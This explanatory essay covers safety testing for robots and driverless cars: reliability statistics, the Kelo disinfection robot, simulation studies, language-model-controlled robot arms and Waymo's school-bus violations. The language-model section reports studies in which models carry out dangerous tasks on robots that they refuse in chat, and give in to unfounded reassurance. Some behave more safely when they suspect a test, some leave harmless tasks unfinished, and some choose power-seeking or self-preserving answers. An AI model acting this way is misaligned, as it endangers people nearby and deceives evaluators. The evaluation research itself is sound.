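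Testing would still take impractically long if testers fixed each fault as it appeared, measured how quickly the program improved, and projected the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which removing six faults cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the later faults appear so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Running tests faster than real time doesn't make the method practical either. For a slower system that receives one input a minute, with a target of one failure in a billion hours, finding the last fault would take 42 years even if testers ran the system a thousand times faster than normal.

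Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, saw the same slowdown in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. Programmers first remove the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later repair improves reliability less.

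Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. If the observer begins with no opinion about the system's reliability, and it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, then:

chance of another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, the system would need to have already run a billion hours without one.

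A good track record gives only limited assurance about the next system. Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten earlier systems and all ten met their target. With no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next system will also succeed, or about an 8% risk that it won't. Adding a long test without failures raises confidence further, but they did not expect a dramatic improvement. Building several versions of the program and letting them vote also has limited benefit, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

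Software can still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But people learned how reliable such products were by using many copies for a long time, and a company deciding whether to release a new system doesn't have that information. This difficulty is now common knowledge among safety engineers. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Alexander and colleagues put the limit for testing software alone at about one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours.

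Many robots have less demanding targets. If the parcel company wants to show that its robots injure someone no more than once in 100,000 trips, it needs 300,000 trips without an injury. A hundred robots each making 20 trips a day would finish in 150 days. But if the robots are unsafe, the company will find out by letting them injure people. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to reach a conclusion with fewer trials.

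### Adding what engineers already know

The RAND calculation ignores everything except miles driven. If engineers have also thoroughly checked a car's simple emergency braking system, it would be odd to ignore that evidence. An assessor can include it using Bayesian statistics, by stating how likely different failure rates seemed before the test and then updating those beliefs with the results. But an assessor who must give a probability for every possible rate may end up inventing most of them, and when the test produces few or no failures, the answer can depend mainly on those invented probabilities.

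Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor needs to give only a confidence θ that the car meets some ambitious goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and a limit on how safe any car could possibly be. Many sets of beliefs fit those statements. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the set that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than *p* is at least:

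θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

An assessor who begins 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs the car to drive 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who begins only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

The smaller number is enough only because the assessor was already 90% confident before the car reached the road, and the test raises that confidence to 95%. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the original 90% was justified. Strigini, who helped to develop the method, has since observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) that expensive analyses claiming accidents to be extremely improbable are "so often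 wrong".

The method also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues extend it to a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million clean miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software, which is one reason earlier safety evidence may no longer be enough after an update.

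### Learning from near misses and staged dangers

Collisions are rare, but near misses are more common, and testers can measure how close each one came. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch suggests using near misses to estimate failure rates with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a set of measurements.

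For the parcel robot, engineers could record the smallest gap between robot and pedestrian on each trip. Suppose the gap is below 40 centimetres on one trip in 100, below 30 on one in 1,000 and below 20 on one in 10,000. If trips keep getting ten times rarer with each 10-centimetre reduction in the gap, the gap will reach zero on about one trip in a million. The team could get a rough estimate of the collision rate from tens of thousands of trips instead of millions.

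This works only if collisions are extreme versions of the near misses, and some are not. For example, a robot that fails to see a child in a doorway may go from a gap of two metres to a collision without any warning in the earlier data. Burton says engineers must support the assumptions behind such estimates with other evidence about the design.

Engineers can also stage the dangerous situation and correct for how rarely it occurs. Suppose a child steps in front of the robot on one real trip in 10,000. Engineers simulate that scene 1,000 times, and the robot hits the child twice. The estimated rate from this cause is 2/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one collision in 5 million trips. Testing on real streets would take 5 million trips on average to produce even one such collision. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. Engineers test dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality,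 then give each result proportionally less weight.

The correction depends on knowing how often the situation occurs. If children step out ten times as often as the team believes, the true risk is ten times the estimate. The simulated robot must also behave like the real one, and the estimate covers only the dangers the team chose to stage. A search for the worst case, like the one Adigun and colleagues ran on their simulated robot arm, doesn't need real frequencies, but it shows only that a hazard can happen, not how often.

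### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a related method for language models. Because a model's replies vary, a tester who asks a question once and gets a harmless reply learns little. If the tester asks it 1,000 times and gets three harmful replies, the question has about a 0.3% chance of producing a harmful reply, which the researchers call its elicitation probability. Even when a test produces no harmful replies, some questions come closer to producing one than others.

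They estimate this probability for every query in a small test and look at the ten highest. Extreme value theory suggests how the highest probability should grow as the number of queries increases. In their model, the logarithm of that probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. An invented example shows the effect:

| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the riskiest query |
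|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A company that tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But by fitting a line to the top results, it could forecast that one query in 100,000 would produce harm 10% of the time.

The researchers tested the method with queries asking Anthropic's Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which gives developers false confidence, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The researchers also forecast how often different instructions from app developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or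 self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their method did better than the simpler model on most measures there too.

Most experiments on dangerous substances measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would produce such an answer more than half the time. This method is more realistic but requires running each query a hundred times or more. Jones and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could reduce the computation needed.

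The method assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the queries users will send. It doesn't account for attackers who study the model's refusals and change tactics, or for people who find new uses for the model after release. Testers must also define the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method cannot forecast a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. The experiments extended the forecasts to at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. A company that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extend them to a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think the trend would hold that far, but they could not check because generating and grading enough answers would have cost too much.

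## A disinfection robot tested in real buildings

Few robot makers can run hundreds of thousands of trips before they sell a product. Kelo, a start-up, had five of its 20 software developers working on its disinfection robot, the Kelo AD. The robot drives itself from room to room and disinfects surfaces with six lamps that emit UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can injure eyes and skin. Its cameras have a 360-degree view, and its software must switch the lamps off when a person is near.

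For *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger (2022) interviewed three of the developers and reviewed the team's test records from June 2020 to April 2021. The team analysed risks, designed test cases in advance and tried the robot in real surroundings, so the project combined all three kinds of testing on a small budget. The study describes how the team worked, but it doesn't measure how many injuries the testing prevented or compare the team with one that worked differently.

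### From the risk sheet to a person behind a desk

Kelo's engineers identified hazards under ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety. They listed ways the robot could hurt someone and estimated how severe and how likely each one was. They also used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers take each component in turn and ask how it could fail and what would happen next. FMEA adds an estimate of how easily the team would notice the defect. The usual score, the risk priority number, multiplies three ratings, often on scales from 1 to 10:

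risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

In an example with invented ratings, failing to see a person behind a desk scores 9 × 4 × 7 = 252, and a worn wheel that stops the robot scores 3 × 6 × 2 = 36. The third rating matters for a camera system because a robot that has missed someone carries on as if the room were empty. Kelo's incident reports had one field for the multiplied score and another for the score after a repair. Like the parcel robot's scores, such ratings may be little more than guesses.

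The engineers took their safety limits for the lamps from European standards on ultraviolet exposure. Because the robot could overexpose a person it failed to detect, they made person detection one of three main subjects for testing, along with navigation and the disinfection routine. One group of person-detection tests dealt with people who were partly hidden, and each test in that group specified what hid them, such as a desk or a wall.

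In such a test, the engineers placed the robot at a set distance from a real person or a poster of one, with a camera facing them. The person could move only their head and limbs. Because the engineers knew where the person was, they could count how often the software missed someone and how often it reported someone who wasn't there.

The tests for this hazard covered two postures, three angles and five kinds of obstruction (counting none), which makes 30 combinations even before varying the distance or the robot's motion. The team therefore grouped situations it expected the robot to handle alike and tested a few from each group, a technique called equivalence partitioning. For distance, the engineers drew up a table of sensor arrangements against ranges from 0 to 10 metres. They coloured a cell green if the light was harmless at that range or they were confident of detection, red if they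 were confident the sensors would fail, and yellow if they were unsure. They focused most tests on the yellow cells and their borders, where they expected to learn the most.

The method works only if the situations in a group are alike. All of Kelo's person-detection tests took place in the same room, in natural light, with one person who was usually still. Even if the robot passed every desk test, the team would still know little about how it would perform at night or with two people walking past the desk.

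Kelo also departed from strict test-first practice. Some performance tests had no expected result, and the team used early measurements to decide what later results should count as a pass. That is reasonable when nobody knows what a new robot can do, but it carries a risk like the one Beck warns of, because the team may set the pass mark at whatever the robot already achieves. The limits on ultraviolet exposure were less prone to this problem because they came from outside the company.

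### Ten months of trials

Two or three times a week, the team ran exploratory tests without a formal plan. One developer tried to make the robot fail, for example by giving it routes with awkward waypoints. The engineers fixed some bugs immediately and added the most useful situations to their planned tests.

Once a feature seemed stable, the team spent a week testing its endurance full time. The engineers raised the difficulty gradually. They tested person detection with the robot standing still, then moving, and later during a complete disinfection run. Long runs also strained the hardware and let the team measure how long parts lasted between failures.

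The campaign produced 46 test reports, 1,656 recordings of robot data and 16 incident reports. The incident reports were overwhelmingly about hardware, while the test reports dealt mainly with software failures. In the field, the developers tried more variations than their documents listed. In the first summer, they also improvised tests that ran detection and navigation together.

Ortega and colleagues report that exploratory testing turned up defects caused by the variety of real surroundings and helped to identify unusual cases that the risk analysis "could have" missed, but they don't name any of these cases. The trials clearly lengthened the list of tests. However, nothing published shows that they identified a new hazard capable of injuring someone, or that any finding delayed the robot's release or changed where it could work, so it is unproven that the trials caught a danger before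 it caused harm.

Part of the reason is a shortage of staff. Kelo had built a tool to link each requirement to its entry in the risk analysis, the tests that checked it and any bugs they revealed. Filling it in by hand took too long for such a small team, and maintaining the tool also took time, so the developers used it only occasionally. They usually matched recordings to reports by date and start time, and many recordings had no report. An engineer checking whether a software update had made the robot worse at seeing people behind desks might have been unable to find the evidence, even if it was on disk.

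### How much simulation can replace

A simulator would have saved Kelo's testers much time. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) examined how many robot bugs a simulator could catch, using 228 bugs that programmers had fixed in ArduPilot, free software that controls over a million drones and other vehicles. For each bug, two researchers separately worked out what it took to trigger it, and a third settled disagreements.

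| What the bug needed | Bugs, out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Particular settings | 81 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| Several events at once | 13 |
| Physical hardware | 10 |

Contrary to what the researchers had expected, most bugs were practical to reproduce in simulation. In one case, a missing line of code meant that a command to release the parachute also spun a motor on a drone that was supposed to be disarmed. The researchers' own testing program exposed the bug with two commands, "disarm" and "parachute".

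These figures show only that a simulator could reproduce bugs that someone already understood, which is easier than finding them. After the ExoMars lander crashed in 2016, at a cost of about $350 million, investigators recreated the crash in simulation, but nobody had simulated those circumstances beforehand. The sample may also favour simple bugs, because those are easier to report and fix. The figures also give all bugs equal weight. *Avis* (2021), a study of ArduPilot and a similar program, found that faults in handling sensors made up 20% of reported bugs but 40% of those that crashed the aircraft. A simulator that feeds the software only healthy sensor readings would miss many of these.

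People who build robots tend to trust simulation less than Timperley and colleagues do. *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with ten practitioners. All knew the theoretical benefits of simulation, but few used it for testing. Several thought simulators were too unlike the real world. One had seen a robot's hardware send strange sensor data at −30°C, which nobody had anticipated. Others objected to the effort. One manager thought it cheaper to pay an intern to test the robot by hand than to build a system that could judge its behaviour automatically. Sponsors and customers also pressed some teams to deliver quickly and skip writing tests.

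Field testing has its own dangers. One person Afzal and colleagues interviewed described a robot arm that moved unexpectedly and hit a tester on the knee.

Researchers have concentrated on simulation, which these practitioners avoid. Of 59 papers that Chur and colleagues classed as about the test environment, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with real-world testing. Both preferences make sense, because the two methods are good at finding different faults. Simulation suits software errors triggered by a particular setting or sequence of commands, since a simulator can run thousands of combinations overnight. It is much less likely to reveal the hardware trouble that filled Kelo's incident reports.

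Engineers can also use field recordings to guide simulation tests. Khatiri and colleagues (2023) reproduced a real drone flight in simulation and then altered its conditions slightly, which led to unstable flight and even crashes. A company like Kelo, with over a thousand recordings on disk, could use this method to learn more from each day in the field with little extra effort. Simply replaying a recording is less useful, since the people in it cannot react if the robot does something new.

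Simulated people are also useful because real people make mistakes. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, consider a worker who carries parts to a robot arm while a driverless cart takes finished ones away. The worker has four possible actions and performs six in a row, giving 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences. The total rises to 512,000 if walking speed and the two coordinates of where the worker puts the part down can each take only five values.

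To make the search manageable, the researchers first discard impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up. They start with sequences close to the correct one, on the grounds that workers are more likely to skip or swap a step than to behave at random. The program then looks for the most dangerous version of each sequence, using a risk score:

- If the robot is moving slowly, the score is 0.
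- If it is moving fast without touching the worker, the score is e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between them, so it rises towards 1 as they get closer.
- If it hits the worker while moving fast, the score is 1 plus the force of the collision divided by the permitted force.

Kelo's tests, with their mostly motionless person, left out this kind of variation.

Results from one situation can be misleading when applied to a similar one. *Legged robots need more testing before real-world use* (Process Online, 2023) describes scenario-based safety tests for legged robots that researchers at Ohio State University and in Shenzhen published in 2022. In simulation, one robot stayed upright in all 100 trials in which the researchers pushed it from the left, but fell in five of ten trials when they applied the same force from the right. By the rule of three, the first result alone would support a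 claim that the robot falls in at most 3% of trials. A tester who assumed that left and right were equivalent would have wrongly applied that claim to pushes from the right.

### Robots that take instructions from a language model

Kelo's engineers wrote routes for their robot in advance. Since 2025, general-purpose language models have become good enough to control robot arms from camera images and spoken or written requests. Nobody can list everything a user might ask for, so the model itself has to recognise when a task is dangerous. Developers have mostly tested this ability in chat.

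In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse unsafe requests in chat also refuse them when controlling a robot. They gave seven leading models five unsafe tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster and pouring bleach and ammonia into the same cup. The models refused 73% of the time when users asked for instructions in text, but only 19% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot's grippers. Giving them a list of the objects in front of them made no real difference, so failure to identify the objects does not fully explain the lower refusal rate.

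The researchers then ran 864 trials on a real two-armed robot. With the same kind of control, six models refused 18% of requests, almost the same rate as in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the robot. In the 174 trials where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers in chat. The study used only one wording for each task, so small changes in wording could shift the percentages.

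Some requests are dangerous only because of something in the room. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven such tasks. In one, a laboratory worker asks the robot to put away anything that needs to stay cold, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for chemicals only. Every version of a task contained the information needed to spot the hazard. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of trials when Alt asked them in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model had flagged the hazard before going ahead.

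The whole increase came from three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% in chat to 80% on the arm, while two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic showed no measurable rise. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, however, the two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, were much less likely to refuse when they controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and controls, and neither explains why the results conflict. A company should therefore be wary of relying on a single benchmark, even one that involves a robot.

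Alt also had a simulated operator push back when a model declined a task. Reassurance without any new facts was often enough to make the model comply. In the fridge task, DeepSeek's model refused and then complied in nine out of ten trials. The OpenAI models never reversed a refusal, but they left 19% to 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, so a test that counted only dangerous actions would have made them look better than they were. Some models also suspected that they were in a test. The three downloadable models behaved more safely when they suspected this, which suggests that simulation may understate the danger.

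Both studies extend Adigun and colleagues' findings on learned components to whole robots. A chat evaluation tests only one part of a robot.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most varied of the new benchmarks. It includes hazards that appear halfway through a task, such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket as the robot lifts a dumbbell over it, and facts the robot must remember, such as a user's allergy. The researchers ran 92 tasks three times each in simulation and 13 tasks once each on a real robot arm. For models without added safeguards, the table gives the share of runs that caused harm or came close to it, such as by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

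| Model | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | Withdrawn |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13 |

Thirteen runs are too few to rank the models closely, but tests on the real robot showed a difference that had not appeared in simulation. In simulation, the two larger OpenAI models rarely declined tasks that involved people. With a real person at the table, four of the five models never managed to move a cleaver safely around a hand or pass someone a small knife, often because they didn't attempt the task. Sun and colleagues found that simulation predicted refusals well, but none of their scenes included a person. Trials with real people would still be necessary for a robot like Kelo's, whose main hazard arises when someone is nearby.

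These tests are becoming easier to set up. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) present free software for running them. They used it to set up a four-task safety test on a real robot in under two days, and each further model took three to eight hours. A team the size of Kelo's could manage that, but it would still need to find suitable tasks. Google DeepMind based part of its ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark on American records of real injuries, according to *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026). Such records give risk-based testing better evidence than a team's guesses, but they mostly describe accidents that didn't involve robots.

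Better models may not make the tests less important. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compared 18 downloadable models on 12,279 planning tasks. Planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose strongly with model size, while safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57%. Three commercial models that reason before answering had higher safety awareness, at 71% to 81%.

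Testing these models on real machines also calls for protection during the test. Leet and colleagues cite earlier trials in which GPT-6 Astra damaged a robot and the researchers had to stop. Their software can cap how far an arm moves in one step, or block a command altogether. Zhu and colleagues withdrew GPT-6 Luna from their physical tests to protect the robot and its operators, after the model moved the real arm unpredictably and struck the table in preliminary trials.

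## Waymo's cars and the stopped school buses

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that shares a parent company with Google, combines all three kinds of testing on a scale that Kelo could not have afforded. Its cars have a much better crash record than human drivers in the same cities. Yet in the autumn of 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and some still did after Waymo updated every car to fix the fault.

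### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides whether a particular version of its software may drive in a particular place. The process begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how the car could endanger people so they can design against those dangers from the start. Waymo then tests the car in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. By 2020 its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, and according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company had learned from experience that no single method was enough.

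*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) sets out the steps for one part of this work:

1. Engineers set acceptance criteria, the results that the software must achieve.
2. They assemble specific scenarios for the area and conditions in which the cars will drive.
3. They run the version they hope to release through every scenario in simulation.
4. They score each run for collisions and serious injuries, and compare the combined result with the criteria.
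5. They compare the simulated results with those of the same software on a test track, to check that the simulator is realistic.

This is close to test-first development, since the engineers set the pass mark before they see the result. The standard is also demanding, because Waymo's collision tests compare the car with an imaginary driver who, unlike many real drivers, is unimpaired and already looking at the danger.

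Waymo drives on public roads both with and without a trained operator behind the wheel. An operator can't prevent every crash. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian with an operator behind the wheel. Waymo examines the software most closely before removing the operator, because after that nobody in the car can correct a mistake. Before a new deployment, the company reviews the results of all its methods in a set order and applies engineering judgement. It has no fixed passing score, and approves the deployment if it finds no unreasonable risk.

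A document called a safety case combines these pieces. Waymo describes it as a formal explanation of how the company determines that a car is safe enough to operate without a human driver. It covers how the system works, how the company tested it and what the tests found. After release, Waymo monitors the cars on the road, and its committees decide what to do about any problems.

### The crash record

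By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate counts calculated from its published figures.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
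| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |

Three serious crashes is a small enough number that chance could have noticeably affected it. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the human benchmark is right, that range would mean a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

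The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common than among human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types in the study was significantly more common. In the latest figures, injury crashes in which one vehicle hits another from behind are only 48% below the human benchmark.

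To build the benchmark, researchers divide the number of crashes in police records from the counties where Waymo operates by the miles that people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, they weight each area's human crash rate by how much Waymo drives there. They also raise the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. They don't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.

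The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then their cars collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles also has a rate of one per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would wrongly make Waymo look twice as dangerous.

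The comparison still has gaps. Human mileage figures are annual averages, so researchers can't adjust for the time of day, even though crashes are more frequent late at night. The average human driver is sometimes drunk or distracted, and beating that average doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. None of the cities gets much snow. The total also combines many versions of the software, so good versions could mask the results of a bad one. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant one, as the RAND calculation would suggest.

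The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers began with the crash reports that Waymo and other companies had sent to the federal government. They removed duplicates and cases that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that test, and 64 of them involved Waymo cars with no driver.

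On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the cars had driven relatively little there. These local figures include crashes that only damaged property, so they don't contradict Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

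IIHS chose its own method but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies are not required to publish. IIHS president David Harkey said the data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### From Atlanta to Austin

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from its side. Texas law requires other drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped, because a child may be about to cross.

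Waymo traced the problem with school buses to a software release dated 20 August 2025, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing.

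The problem came to public attention after an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached the bus from a side street and stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off on the right. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from there.

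NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a local television station broadcast a video. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. They had happened in Atlanta, where the schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

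The Austin school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch motorists who passed illegally. News of the Atlanta case prompted the district's police to search the footage for Waymo cars. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes assistant chief Travis Pickford as saying that the bus drivers had reported nothing. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

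On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring identified a car that had slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then driven on too soon. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the conflict between stopping for a bus and keeping out of its way. The company's Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent update on 30 October. After "successful validation", in the recall report's words, Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November.

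On 5 November, Waymo assured the school district, Austin ISD, that software updates were in place. The district then recorded five more violations. Its lawyers argued in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that the updates clearly weren't working. They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

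That conclusion was premature. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the latest of the 19 violations to 14 November, three days before the last cars received the update. But Waymo's assurance was also premature, because the installation was only beginning on 5 November.

Waymo refused to pause its service. Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that company officials at first rejected the district's view that the cars were a threat to students. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had stopped driving at those hours or planned to. On 2 December, the company's Safety Board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It owned all the cars and had already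 updated them, so the recall did not change how they drove.

Early that month, the district offered its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for further tests. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session, which it later described as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Afterwards, Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations", the district's transport director told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports incidents on dates including 11, 13 and 19 December. On the 19th, a Waymo car slowed but didn't stop completely while an adult and a child were crossing the road in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.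 Children were visible in seven of the 22 incidents that Austin's cameras had recorded by then.

### The question the car asked

The violation of 12 January 2026 was different because the car initially stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

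The car then sent a query to Waymo's remote assistance service, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Remote assistants don't drive the car, but they can answer queries about unclear scenes. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, four before the Waymo car and one after it. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March, but the software conflict from August is not needed to explain the incident. A test of the car alone would have missed this failure, because a human assistant made the mistake. A fuller test would have included the assistants, the images they saw and the wording of the question.

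### What happened after the update

Austin's school district had issued Waymo 25 tickets by March 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the update had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

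Both statements can be true. NHTSA gave a count, and the period after the update lasted nearly a year, while Waymo expanded to more cities. Knowing whether the cars behaved better would require the share of encounters with stopped buses that went wrong. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters and for details of every relevant test it had run or planned.

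The Austin tickets suggest that the update partly worked. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the update, and six in about 15 weeks from then until early March, or 0.4 a week. At that lower rate, Austin alone would have recorded about eight more in roughly 20 weeks of term between March and November, so a complete absence of tickets would be unlikely to be due to chance. It probably reflects later changes, provided the cars were still meeting as many buses.

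Outside Austin, a lack of tickets is weaker evidence that the cars obeyed the law. Before Austin issues a ticket, a camera has to record the car, a contractor has to select the video and a police officer has to agree that the driver broke the law. A city without such a system could have had the same violations and issued no tickets.

### Why crash statistics could not reveal the fault

Waymo reported no collisions from the August fault, so the fault added nothing to the company's crash figures. A car that passes a stopped school bus while a child is in the road, but hits no one, counts the same in those figures as a car that waits.

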